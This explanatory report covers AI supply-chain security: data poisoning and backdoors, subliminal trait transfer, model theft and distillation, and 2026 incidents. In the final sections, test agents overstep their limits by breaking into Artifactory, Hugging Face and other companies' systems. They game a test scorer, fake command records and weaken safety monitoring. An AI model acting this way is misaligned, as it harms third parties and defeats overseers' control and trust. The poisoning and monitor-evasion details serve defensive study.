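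The experiment doesn't show that 250 documents would compromise a current frontier model. Thirteen billion parameters is small by today's standards, and gibberish is an easy behavior to learn. Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether a backdoor from pretraining survives realistic later training. In one of their smaller experiments, a trigger made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text slowly weakened that backdoor. By contrast, the backdoors in the "sleeper agent" models that Evan Hubinger and colleagues built in 2024 survived several kinds of safety training, but Hubinger's team had installed them after pretraining.

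Outside the laboratory, a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator planted text in public code repositories that became part of the training data for DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model. Banerjee and Aarne report that this let users get around the model's safeguards. Planted text can also look unlike the behavior it causes. *Story Imprinting* (2026) describes a backdoor installed with 100 stories about fictional people, which made up 1.7% of the training set. The assistant gave harmful advice to rude users and stayed helpful otherwise.

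Filters help less than their accuracy suggests. Banerjee and Aarne consider one that removes 99.9% of poisoned documents. To get 250 past it, an attacker must plant 250,000, or about 287 million tokens, which is only about 0.0003% of a training set of 100 trillion tokens. This calculation assumes that 250 poisoned documents are also enough for models hundreds of times larger than any that Souly and colleagues trained.

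Outsiders can plant text on the public web, but they can't normally reach the smaller private datasets that developers use later in training. An attacker who hijacks a research agent that prepares those datasets gains an insider's access to them.

### Traits in harmless-looking data

In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can pass on a trait through data with no visible connection to it, an effect they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes and repeats the experiment. A "teacher" model is told to love cats and then continues lists of three-digit numbers. A filter discards any answer that contains anything but numbers. A "student", which starts as a copy of the same model without the instruction, trains on 10,000 of the remaining lists. When asked for its favorite animal, the student then often says the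 cat.

This probably happens because the teacher and student started with the same weights. The instruction slightly changes which numbers the teacher picks, and training the student to pick similar numbers also makes it more like the teacher in other respects. Cloud and colleagues proved that one small enough training step on any of the teacher's output moves the student's weights toward the teacher's. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) notes that the trait doesn't pass between models with different origins.

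Nief and colleagues doubt that the effect is robust. Most experiments on openly available models use LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on instead of all the weights. When Nief and colleagues trained all the weights, the effect vanished, so a developer that retrains a whole model may face less risk from this version of the effect. The effect also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation. In one test, a student model named wolves in 50% of its answers under the system prompt it had trained with, but in 13% without a system prompt.

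In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found a version that is harder to dismiss. Their teacher model was told to favor a target, such as the United Kingdom or Ronald Reagan, while giving short answers to ordinary requests. The researchers deleted answers that mentioned the target or that an AI judge rated as favorable to it. Students trained on the remaining answers still came to favor the target, even when they belonged to a different model family from the teacher.

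In one case, the teacher was Google's Gemma 3 and the student was OpenAI's GPT-4.1. After training, GPT-4.1 named Reagan in 80% of its answers to questions about its favorites. The figure was 64% when an AI judge that knew exactly how the attack worked had filtered the data, and 60% when another model had instead reworded every answer. Neither AI judges nor word counts flagged more than 6% of the poisoned examples, about the same rate as for clean ones.

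Unlike Souly's backdoors, Phantom Transfer depends on the share of the data that is poisoned. Poisoning 2,000 of 5,000 examples worked as well as poisoning 4,000 of 10,000, and in the main tests every example was poisoned. An outsider could rarely poison so much of a dataset, but a compromised model that writes the whole dataset could. A developer that relies on a single model to generate the data for a stage of training therefore creates the conditions in which this attack works best.

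### Finding and removing a hidden trait

Until recently, methods for blocking such traits required the developer to know which trait to look for. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that works without that knowledge. The suspect teacher generates datasets for several unrelated tasks, and a separate copy of the same student trains on each. The copies learn different skills, but the hidden trait should change all of them in much the same way.

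To isolate that common change, let m be the average change in the students' weights, and let S be a matrix recording how much the changes vary between datasets in each direction. The trait's estimated direction is S⁻¹m, scaled to length one. Multiplying by S⁻¹ gives less weight to directions in which the changes vary more between datasets.

Egan and colleagues used a teacher model with a favorite animal to generate ten datasets, including arithmetic, news summaries and lists of minerals. They estimated the direction from nine of the datasets and subtracted it from a model trained on the tenth. This removed the preference without harming performance on any task they could score. When they exaggerated the direction, the model mentioned the animal in answers to unrelated questions, such as one about the capital of France. An investigator could use this to identify the trait.

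They tested only one 7-billion-parameter model with LoRA, and the trait was always active. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) has a similar limit. Its detector for traits carried in a model's vocabulary scored above 0.99, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and a repair also worked. But it offers no comparable fix for behavior that depends on conditions.

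Audits of finished models have the same weakness. When Draganov and colleagues questioned models with a constant bias directly, an AI judge found something odd in every evaluation, but it also did so in 30% of evaluations of a clean model. The same questions were much less effective on backdoored models. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* describes an experiment in which Lamerton and Roger trained models to favor someone only under specific conditions. Auditors who could only converse with the models failed to tell them from normal ones, and direct questioning never worked, even when the auditors knew roughly what kind of loyalty to look for.

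### How many models a flaw can reach

Suppose a flaw takes a year to find, and each model passes it to the next. The flaw passes through two generations if a developer trains two models a year, and twelve if it trains one a month. If each retraining instead has probability q of removing the flaw for good, the flaw survives n generations with probability (1 − q)^n, and the expected number of flawed successors is (1 − q) + (1 − q)² + … + (1 − q)^n.

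| Chance that a retraining removes the flaw | Survives 2 generations | Survives 12 generations | Expected flawed models out of 2 | Expected flawed models out of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% | 2 | 12 |
| 1% | 98% | 89% | 2.0 | 11.2 |
| 10% | 81% | 28% | 1.7 | 6.5 |
| 30% | 49% | 1.4% | 1.2 | 2.3 |
| 50% | 25% | 0.02% | 0.8 | 1.0 |

On these figures, frequent retraining makes the flaw less likely to survive the year, but a monthly retraining is probably less likely to remove it than a half-yearly one, because a monthly model is likely to get less fresh training and reuse more old data. Suppose six monthly retrainings together remove the flaw as often as one half-yearly retraining does. A 30% chance of removal per half-year then corresponds to about 5.8% per month. The flaw has a 49% chance of surviving the year under either schedule, but the developer with monthly models has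 8.3 flawed successors on average, while the developer with half-yearly models has 1.2.

The formula also assumes that each retraining is equally likely to remove a flaw, however many retrainings the flaw has already survived, although some flaws are surely harder to remove than others. If half of all flaws disappear at the first retraining and the rest never do, the chance of removal starts at 50%, as in the bottom row of the table, but the chance of surviving twelve generations is 50% rather than the 0.02% the formula gives. A flaw can also come back if the developer keeps the old model's data and reuses it.

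Existing experiments provide little evidence about the true value of q. Studies of subliminal learning have looked at one step from teacher to student, and *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* lists persistence over several steps as an open question. How far tampering persists greatly affects how much work cleanup takes, because every flawed model may have produced code and data and graded other models before anyone found the problem.

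### Records, rebuilding and earlier checkpoints

A developer can trace a flaw only if it knows what went into each model. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if the file changes, and a digital signature shows whose account approved that fingerprint. Banerjee and Aarne recommend signing every checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights), keeping training data in storage that nobody can overwrite, and recording which model produced each AI-generated example. If a model turned out to be compromised, investigators could then look up all its recorded output and every model trained on that output.

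A signature shows that a file hasn't changed since someone signed it, so it doesn't protect against poison that was already there. It also fails if the attacker controls the accounts that sign, as when the LiteLLM attacker approved a malicious release with a second stolen token. To make training fully auditable, a developer might have to save the weights, data and settings at every step, which Banerjee and Aarne expect would create major storage bottlenecks. Forethought favors tamper-proof tracking of all training data, but in a January note it suspected that leading companies relied only on audits of the finished model.

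Independent rebuilding works best for the ordinary software around a model. Two teams can compile the training code separately and compare the results, much as Wheeler proposed. A developer could check the model itself by repeating the training and comparing behavior instead of weights. But a second frontier training run is very expensive, and poison in the shared data would affect both models. A student from a different model family would block subliminal learning but not Phantom Transfer. Having an unrelated model write the data again should block both, provided that model is clean. Banerjee and Aarne also want research into training runs that give exactly the same result each time, so that the results could be compared bit for bit.

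A developer that discovers tampering may have to return to a checkpoint from before it began, which requires knowing when it began. If the developer trains a new model every month and discovers the tampering a year late, the last clean model could be twelve generations old. The developer would lose much of the year's progress and would have to check any data or code from the flawed models before it could safely reuse it. An old checkpoint can help because it can't contain flaws introduced later, but it may not be capable enough to analyze later models' work.

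An attacker could also swap the finished model for another without tampering with training. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* describes a defense called inference verification, which checks that outputs come from a specific set of weights. By October 2026 Anthropic had a prototype running on the systems that serve its models. While developing it, the company began signing all internal traffic that carries model output, and this has caught one very rare, harmless glitch.

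Such a check could expose a swapped model or an altered output before either contaminated new training data, but it can't show that the approved weights are sound. Thompson's hidden code was in the official compiler, so checking that everyone used the official compiler would have found nothing wrong.

Anthropic also has a broader goal, called "eyes on everything", of keeping central records of all its critical AI development activities and having AI systems search them for signs of theft, sabotage or manipulation by people or models. The target date is January 1, 2027, though the company has postponed another security goal this year. These searches could uncover tampering sooner. If discovery took three months instead of a year, the developer that produces a new model each month would have at most three flawed successors instead of twelve.

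A person or an AI still has to recognize the harmful entry. A log might show that an agent added 10,000 short, polite answers to a dataset, but not that they carry a hidden preference. Anthropic has tried a related check, comparing a sample of its later training data and rewards with Claude's constitution, the document describing how Claude should behave. The check found nothing that existing reviews weren't already catching, so Anthropic stopped running it routinely, and a recent repeat again flagged nothing. These results are some evidence against crude tampering, but hardly any against tampering like Phantom Transfer, where AI judges flagged poisoned and clean examples about equally often.

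The AI system that searches the records may also descend from a compromised model. Banerjee and Aarne suggest testing data filters by planting known malicious examples, and a developer could test its record-searching system the same way. If the system missed the planted entries, the developer would know something was wrong. But a system with a backdoor could catch every planted entry and still ignore any entry that contained its trigger.

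## Theft of models and methods that can do AI research

Tampering leaves a developer with a worse model than it meant to build, while theft gives someone else a good one. Companies have long guarded model weights because a thief could use an expensive model without paying to train it. Automation adds another reason. A model that can do AI research is a workforce that anyone with the weights can copy, so a thief may gain future progress as well as a present product. This argument has five premises:

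1. Current models can do a substantial part of AI research.
2. Anyone who has the weights can run as many copies as their chips allow.
3. The thief can turn this labor into better models.
4. The thief couldn't get something nearly as useful by cheaper means.
5. The benefit lasts long enough to matter before the stolen model is out of date.

Nobody seriously disputes that models can be copied. A company that steals a model can run ten thousand copies at once, whereas poaching a researcher adds only one person. The claim that models can do AI research is only partly true so far. At OpenAI, agents finish under half of two-to-four-hour tasks unaided, and people still choose most of what to try. The agents also rely on tools, documents and staff that don't come with the weights. A thief would therefore get many agents capable of roughly junior-level work, but would still need people to manage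 them. The other three premises depend heavily on the thief's computing power and on the alternatives to stealing.

### A thief with a tenth of the computing power

Suppose a rival has a tenth of a developer's computing power, and its best model matches the developer's best model of eight months ago. These numbers are roughly realistic for Chinese and American companies. Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

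The rival now steals the weights of the developer's best model. If the developer runs 100,000 research agents on a tenth of its chips, the rival can run 10,000 on a tenth of its own. It could match the developer's 100,000 only by using every chip it has, which would leave none for experiments or training.

Once the rival has the stolen model running, the developer's eight-month lead in present ability disappears. The lead opens up again as the developer keeps improving. If the rival then progresses at a fraction r of the developer's pace, the lead after t months is (1 − r)t months, and it returns to eight months after 8/(1 − r) months.

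Before the theft, the rival could stay a constant distance behind with few chips because it copied ideas that others had already tested. Once it reaches the front, it has less to copy, so r depends more on its own computing power. Nobody knows exactly how r depends on computing power, but three simple assumptions give a range.

| How the pace of progress depends on computing power | Rival's pace (r) | Months until the lead is back to eight |
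|---|---|---|
| In proportion | 0.10 | 8.9 |
| With its square root | 0.32 | 11.7 |
| With its cube root | 0.46 | 14.9 |

The rival would get most of this benefit even if the stolen model were useless for research, because it would still have a better product. The model's research ability matters only as far as it raises r. If it raised r from 0.32 to 0.5, the lead would take 16 months to return instead of about 12. On these invented but plausible numbers, future progress adds about a third to the value of the theft. That fraction would grow as models take over more of the research.

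The rival still lacks the developer's chips, private data, training environments and training code, as well as staff who remember which ideas failed. The lack of chips is a serious handicap because, as Epoch AI notes, AI companies use most of their computing power for experiments, and ten thousand agents can propose many experiments that the rival doesn't have the chips to run.

### Is computing power a good enough defense?

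Epoch AI doubts that companies with a tenth of the leaders' computing power can fully compete at the frontier, whether they invent methods, copy them or train on a leader's outputs. It also expects leading companies to gain more over the next few years from running many copies of their best models on research. This could widen their lead even if the ratio of their chips to their competitors' stayed the same. A developer might conclude that it can tolerate some risk of theft, since a thief with too few chips would soon fall behind again.

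That conclusion depends on who the thief is. A government could pool the chips of several companies. Under the square-root assumption, a thief with half the developer's computing power would progress at 71% of the developer's pace, and the developer would need 27 months to regain its lead. A thief who stays hidden in the developer's network could also steal the next model, and then the developer might never regain its lead.

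Some thieves wouldn't want to do AI research. A criminal group or an intelligence agency could use a stolen model to break into other people's systems, which takes far fewer chips than training a new model. A shortage of chips therefore limits what a thief gains from a model's research ability, but does much less to limit other harm. *Closing the AI Security Gap* argues that internal models are especially dangerous if stolen because, for testing and research, developers keep versions without safeguards. It judges that leading companies are protected roughly to RAND's level 3, which isn't enough against a capable state.

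### Copying a model through its outputs

A rival can also learn from a model without stealing its weights. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the answers of a stronger one. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. They can do the same with a competitor's model by sending it millions of questions, though this usually violates the competitor's terms of service.

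In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*). Anthropic at first attributed 28.8 million exchanges in a later campaign, between April 22 and June 5, to operators affiliated with Alibaba, according to Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*. By September, Anthropic had counted over 151 million from May to July, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day (*Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, 2026). The operators made Claude write out its reasoning before each answer, then used the transcripts to train Alibaba's Qwen models.

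Observers disagree about how much distillation helps Chinese AI companies. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) calls it the core of these companies' development strategy. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) argues that copied answers mostly provide a starting point, and that the large gains come from reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* calls the effect of the campaigns Anthropic described in February very mixed. The agencies infer distillation's importance largely from the scale and sophistication of the copying. This shows how much the companies wanted the data, but not how good their models would have been without it.

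Epoch AI's tentative middle estimate is that distillation might reduce the computing power needed for broadly similar abilities several times over, though probably not tenfold. Distillation can also work with surprisingly little data. About 4 billion tokens were enough to pass much of the reasoning ability of DeepSeek's R1 model to smaller models, while MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude. But the smallest model distilled from R1, with 1.5 billion parameters, solved only 29% of problems on a mathematics contest where R1 solved 80%.

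For a rival that wants research labor, using the model may be more valuable than copying it. Anthropic found that Alibaba also used Claude to help build its infrastructure for model development, create reinforcement learning environments and study new model designs. Outsiders can already get the same research ability by paying for accounts, which is the strongest objection to the idea that automation makes weights much more valuable to steal.

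However, a rented model is less useful to a rival than a stolen one. The owner can watch how customers use it, close their accounts and keep its best models off the market. Anthropic had seen no distillation attempts against Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which it doesn't offer to the general public. A thief with the weights could run the model in secret, remove its safeguards and retrain it.

Owners can also make copying harder. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists warning signs such as accounts that are active day and night and new subscriptions that reach their limits almost immediately. The agencies suggest giving suspected copiers subtly altered answers or quietly sending their questions to a weaker model. But honest customers increasingly run agents overnight, and a wrongly suspected customer would get worse service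 without knowing why.

### Free models and stolen models that age

Anyone can download an open-weight model, so a thief gains only the difference between the stolen model and the best free one. For public models, that difference is measured in months. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, and Epoch AI found that Chinese models were four months behind American ones at their closest. Under the square-root assumption, if the lead in the example were four months instead of eight, it would return in just under six months, and the theft would be worth much less.

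A four-month gap can take longer than four months to close. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* points out that such figures usually measure how long ago the leader reached the follower's present level. A follower moving at half the leader's pace would need eight months to reach the leader's present level. The gap also depends partly on copying. The NSA, CISA and FBI advisory reports that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 partly on data from Claude Fable 5, so better protection of outputs might widen the gap.

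More importantly, these comparisons leave out unreleased models. A thief inside a developer's systems could take one, and METR's work suggests that such models caused Anthropic's recent acceleration. Fist and colleagues warn that automation could widen the gap between what companies use internally and what they sell. Theft could then become more valuable even if open-weight models keep pace with public ones.

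Another objection, that fast progress soon makes a stolen model obsolete, is only partly right, because fast progress also means there is more to steal. Suppose the developer's pace doubles after the theft while the rival's stays at 0.32 of the developer's old pace. The developer would then regain a lead worth eight months of progress at the old pace in under five months instead of about 12. But if the developer had already been moving at the doubled pace before the theft, its eight-month lead would contain 16 months of progress at the old pace. The thief would gain all of it, and the developer would need nine and a half months to restore the lead.

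### Algorithmic insights

An algorithmic insight can improve many models, while stolen weights give the thief only one. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of a model's answers guide its training. Someone who stole the core techniques before publication would not have gained a new model to run, but could have improved every language model they trained afterward.

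The rival with a tenth of the developer's chips may also be using older methods. If better algorithms still cut the computing power needed for training by half every eight months, a rival whose methods are eight months old trains as though it had a twentieth of the chips. Stealing all the missing methods would bring it back to a tenth. Stealing the weights would close the gap in present ability at once, but the rival would still have much of this handicap when it trained its next model.

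Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that a stolen method is of little use without chips, data and engineers. Automation weakens this protection because agents can now write much of the code needed to implement a method. But automation may also help rivals discover the same idea independently, so a secret may lose its value sooner. Insights can stay valuable for anywhere from weeks to years.

A developer can rule out whole groups of attacks by keeping weights off laptops, but it can't do the same with ideas. A simple idea is easier to steal than tens of thousands of lines of code, and an idea that many teams need is harder to keep secret than one known to three people. Outsiders can also work out some methods from a model's behavior. The most valuable ideas aren't reliably the hardest to steal. The transformer, the design behind most modern language models, is simple enough that someone could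 have given away its central idea in an overheard phone call.

The RAND team asked 20 specialists which attackers could carry out which attacks. They thought even amateurs could exploit exposed passwords, badly configured systems, former employees and tampered software packages. They worried most about leaks through people. Another danger they raised, which grows with automation, is that an internal AI assistant with access to the whole codebase may show secrets to someone who shouldn't see them.

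The main defense is compartmentalization, dividing secrets so that each person and system can reach only some of them. This can start as an informal habit of sharing sensitive work only with the teams that need it. A stricter company keeps formal lists of who may see what, monitors information that moves between groups and bans removable drives. To defend against states, it would encrypt each compartment separately, so that even a planted employee with high privileges could reach only one. At the highest level of security, nobody would work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also recommend careful exit procedures and "canary traps", false information that identifies the source of a leak.

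Research agents could make compartments easier to maintain. A developer can start an agent afresh for each task with access to a single project, whereas a person who changes teams still remembers what the old team knew. If agents do more of the detailed work, fewer people may need to know the details. But an agent is more useful when it can combine ideas from many projects, and a model trained on the company's own code may carry secrets to other compartments and to anyone who steals its weights. For this reason, the RAND measures include control over which insights go into training data, starting at the second of the five levels.

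The specialists disagreed about more expensive measures, such as soundproof rooms and shielding against stray signals. Those from ordinary cybersecurity questioned whether these were worth the money, while those from intelligence mostly thought them essential for defending against states. Few disputed the benefit or the cost of strong protection, so they disagreed mainly about how much the secrets were worth.

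### Breaches and insider cases in 2026

In the best-known cases of 2026, people gained access to a model or to confidential conversations, but the companies reported no theft of weights.

In April, a small group began using Claude Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced its restricted release. Fortune (2026) reports that one member worked for an Anthropic contractor, and that the group guessed where the model was located from information that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training startup. A leak at one supplier had thus helped outsiders get in through another. The group was still using the model when the news broke, though reportedly not for cyberattacks. Anthropic found no evidence that its core systems were affected, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*. The group could use the model but had no copy of it,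 so Anthropic could still shut the group out.

Anthropic also leaked information by accident. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that in March a badly configured publishing system revealed details of Mythos Preview early, and that the company later exposed Claude Code's source code.

In October the security startup Cathedral reported that it had broken into Anthropic's business systems. According to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*, Cathedral's human researchers tried for days and failed, but its AI agents then found a way in through other companies' business software in less than 12 hours. The agents reached meeting transcripts, salary information, internal messages, and contact and account details for some customers and partners, but not source code or model weights. Inc. Russia adds that they had no access to customers' conversations with Claude and that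 there was no sign of anyone else using the flaws.

Anthropic said it had detected some of the activity through its own monitoring before Cathedral reported it, and had cut off access the same day. It accused Cathedral of exaggerating the danger and breaking the rules of its program for outside testers, while Cathedral said it had accessed as little data as possible. Alex Stamos, the security chief at the AI company Cognition, called the findings serious and thought Anthropic could have managed its outside software better. It is only partly reassuring that no code was stolen, because Inc. Russia reports that some of the messages discussed Anthropic's most advanced models, and such conversations are likely to contain algorithmic insights. In 2023 a hacker took design details from an internal OpenAI forum without entering the systems where the company built its models, according to the Honolulu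 Star-Advertiser's *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that China could, too* (2024).

On September 30, 2026, OpenAI found a thumb-sized recording device plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. The Korea Times' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports that the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer, whom prosecutors charged with trying to intercept conversations, though the charge remains unproven. OpenAI had no indication that the engineer had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data. The News International's *FBI arrests OpenAI engineer accused of planting hidden recording device in office* reports that the device had been in place for about two days and that its stored data were encrypted and inaccessible, so it is less clear what it recorded.

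The FBI alleges that the engineer spent about a month asking an AI agent about meeting rooms and their calendars, according to The AZB's *FBI Arrests Former OpenAI Engineer Over Alleged Hidden Recording Device*. OpenAI used its own models to trace the device to a suspect. If the allegations are true, the case supports the specialists who wanted protection against bugs and other physical surveillance, because guarding the servers would not have stopped anyone from recording a meeting.

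Stricter control of information can also discourage legitimate speech. The AZB reports that OpenAI recently dismissed three researchers for allegedly breaking its rules on sensitive information. The researchers dispute the company's account and fear that employees will find it harder to discuss AI safety. The RAND measures include whistleblower protection from the second level up, so a company that follows them would have to tighten secrecy while keeping a safe way for staff to report dangers.

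## AI agents that break into systems while doing their tasks

The engineer accused of hiding a recorder at OpenAI already worked there, so stronger outer defenses would not have helped. Research agents also work inside the company. In 2026, several developers found that their own models had broken into computer systems, including some that belonged to other companies, without instructions from any outsider.

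Martin and Mercer (2025), in *I'm Sorry Dave*, describe a human insider as someone who abuses an organization's trust in ways that could do harm, and they apply the same definition to AI systems. An agent can become a harmful insider because an outsider subverts it, because training gave it harmful aims, or because it oversteps, meaning it pursues its assigned task by methods its developer doesn't allow. These causes need different remedies. For example, a filter on incoming text may prevent subversion but not overstepping. An agent with harmful aims always has a reason to hide them, while an overstepping agent may write down exactly what it is doing. As far as investigators could tell, the 2026 break-ins were cases of overstepping.

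### What carries over from human insiders

Governments and companies have decades of experience with human insiders, and some of it applies to agents. Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) note in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* that US government definitions include harm that an insider does "wittingly or unwittingly". A company can therefore restrict an agent's access without first settling whether the agent can intend anything. They recommend testing models in the setting where they will work, monitoring them continuously, and deciding in advance which behavior will lead to a model losing its access. But most existing rules cover only people, so an organization may have a program to monitor its staff but not one for its agents.

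The practice of limiting employees' access also applies to AI agents. Employees tend to accumulate permissions because nobody cancels the old ones when they change jobs. Martin and Mercer expect agents to have too much access from the start, because companies use AI largely to process huge amounts of information, which requires wide access.

Deterrence doesn't carry over from people to AI agents, since an agent can't go to prison and it is unclear who should answer for what it does. Background checks don't carry over either, because they look for things like debts and grievances. Specialists still struggle to find reliable warning signs in people, and they know even less about what to look for in a model. A developer might be able to evaluate a model in a day, while judging a person's trustworthiness takes much longer, but this only helps if the model behaves the same way outside the tests.

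Human insiders are also usually few, whereas thousands of copies of one model may share a tendency to break a certain rule.

### Warnings in May and June

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking a test of hacking ability, but OpenAI traced the first signs of trouble to ordinary training tasks two months earlier.

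OpenAI ran its agents in sandboxes, isolated workspaces that were supposed to have little or no internet access. The agents still needed software packages, so OpenAI gave them access to its own copy of Artifactory, a program that stores and supplies packages. Many agents shared a login for it.

On May 8, an agent in training had to complete a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive. It couldn't reach the files, so the task was impossible, which OpenAI hadn't intended. The agent tried to make Artifactory fetch them, which failed but left a file in Artifactory. Four days later, another agent needed a missing protein database and left a note there asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found such notes and began to write their own. They could do this without breaking anything because the shared login let them all read and write in the same place.

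By May 26, agents had used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet, partly by using information from this improvised message board. An internal team noticed both the board and the forbidden internet access around then. Agents kept using Artifactory in these ways through June.

On June 26, agents used another, previously unknown flaw to gain administrator rights in Artifactory. They were working on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known weakness in a program into a working attack. The next day, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to a scan of its internal network. Responders traced the scan to the ExploitGym run and saw that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a way into the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

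The responders knew that the agents were attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure instead of the test's target, and this should have been enough to stop the run. Their decision is still understandable, because scans are normal in a hacking test and nobody had yet reported any damage.

### From the July outage to the break-in

The agents sent Artifactory so much traffic that it failed late on July 4. The next day, responders found an account the agents had created and software they had installed, which meant the agents had administrator control. OpenAI took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials. It then rebuilt the service, removed the shared login from new jobs and blocked the flaws it knew about. But the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't realize that agents were communicating with each other, or why this mattered. Hacking tests resumed on July 7.

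Agents reached the internet again just after midnight UTC on July 8, and by that evening they had a new message board. Most of them ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. The earlier message board and internet route were available during the model's training, and OpenAI found that this training had sometimes rewarded agents for using improvised channels. OpenAI had closed the known holes, but the model had probably already learned to look for others.

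METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the best outside account of what followed. About 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files in five days, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model operating without its usual safeguards, and nearly all the rest on the research model.

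Many of these agents had impossible tasks. According to OpenAI, ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from this unsolved group. The agents soon worked out how to generate the secret code that proves a successful attack. But they had read the paper describing the test, and they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained the code. Hundreds of agents spent days looking for ways to fool this check. OpenAI had not set one up, so the agents could have passed by submitting the code.

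METR concluded that the agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, though many were also looking for solutions. On July 10, one agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials that had leaked into a public dataset and posted them on the board. On July 11, agents exploited weaknesses in how Hugging Face processed uploaded data. In less than 13 hours, they went from running code on one machine to having administrator access in several groups of machines. They ran code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Early on July 12, most of the agents on the board stopped running, for reasons METR couldn't determine. Hugging Face locked out the rest on July 13.

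The agents' written reasoning shows that they often recognized the attack as out of bounds. One noted that the user had authorized only the test's target server, not Hugging Face's infrastructure. This rarely stopped them. Of the 533 agents active on the board when the attack began, over 90% joined in. Some also ran experiments for the group, giving up their own chance of passing the test.

### How OpenAI discovered the attack

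Hugging Face announced on July 16 that someone had broken into its systems. The next day, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

On July 19, a monitoring alert led OpenAI to a separate break-in on its own systems. Agents had exploited a publicly known flaw in an unpatched Linux machine and moved to other parts of the network. They read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alarm. Responders began stopping the test runs about five and a half hours after the alert. On July 20 they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and the two companies realized they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly on July 21.

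Also on July 19, agents running on a different model found keys that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator access. Martin and Mercer had thought it less plausible that an AI system could keep doing harm after an organization removed it, as a dismissed employee might. In this case the danger came from the keys, so cleaning up after agents involves removing what they left in the system as well as switching them off.

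OpenAI says its current monitor, which reads models' written reasoning, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This is encouraging, but an attack is easier to catch after it has been studied. The agents had also begun to tamper with their own records, faking the record of at least one command in about 7% of the transcripts METR examined. These were small, obvious experiments, and the agents' stated purpose was to fool the automated scorer, but the same technique could mislead a human investigator.

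METR's account has limits too. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models behind the attack. They could not rule out that it had misled them. OpenAI also set the dates they could investigate, which left out the May warnings and the July 19 break-in.

### Break-ins at other developers

The disclosure led Anthropic to review its own records of 141,006 test runs. On July 30, it reported that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organizations, and it later found a fourth incident. Each time, the prompt said that Claude was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the test connected. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with a name similar to that of the test's fictional target. An internal research model broke into several accounts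 and stopped once it realized that they were real.

Anthropic considers the Claude Mythos 5 incident the most worrying. The model published a malicious package on PyPI, the package index that the attacker who targeted LiteLLM also used. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.

Anthropic first described these incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude had written that it was in a simulation. It withdrew that judgment in September, after its researchers reran Mythos 5 from points in the original session and added evidence that the systems were real. The model acknowledged the possible harm more often but continued the attack until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that its models had dismissed evidence that should have stopped them and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

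The model's stated belief could also mislead other AI systems. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, and about 50% when it couldn't. OpenAI's new monitoring relies partly on models' reasoning, so a monitor may need to judge a model's actions separately from its explanations.

Meta also said that one of its models had hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. Google has confirmed a similar case. In October, OpenAI described agents that had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring.

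### Bad security or bad behavior?

Many security practitioners think the developers neglected basic precautions. In *When AI doesn’t know the target is real*, a post for the security company Sophos, McKerchar calls the OpenAI case "more of a containment story than an attacker story" and argues that principles known for three decades still determine such outcomes. Much of the record supports this view. OpenAI had many agents share one login and ran its tests on an unpatched machine. Anthropic believes its four incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended.

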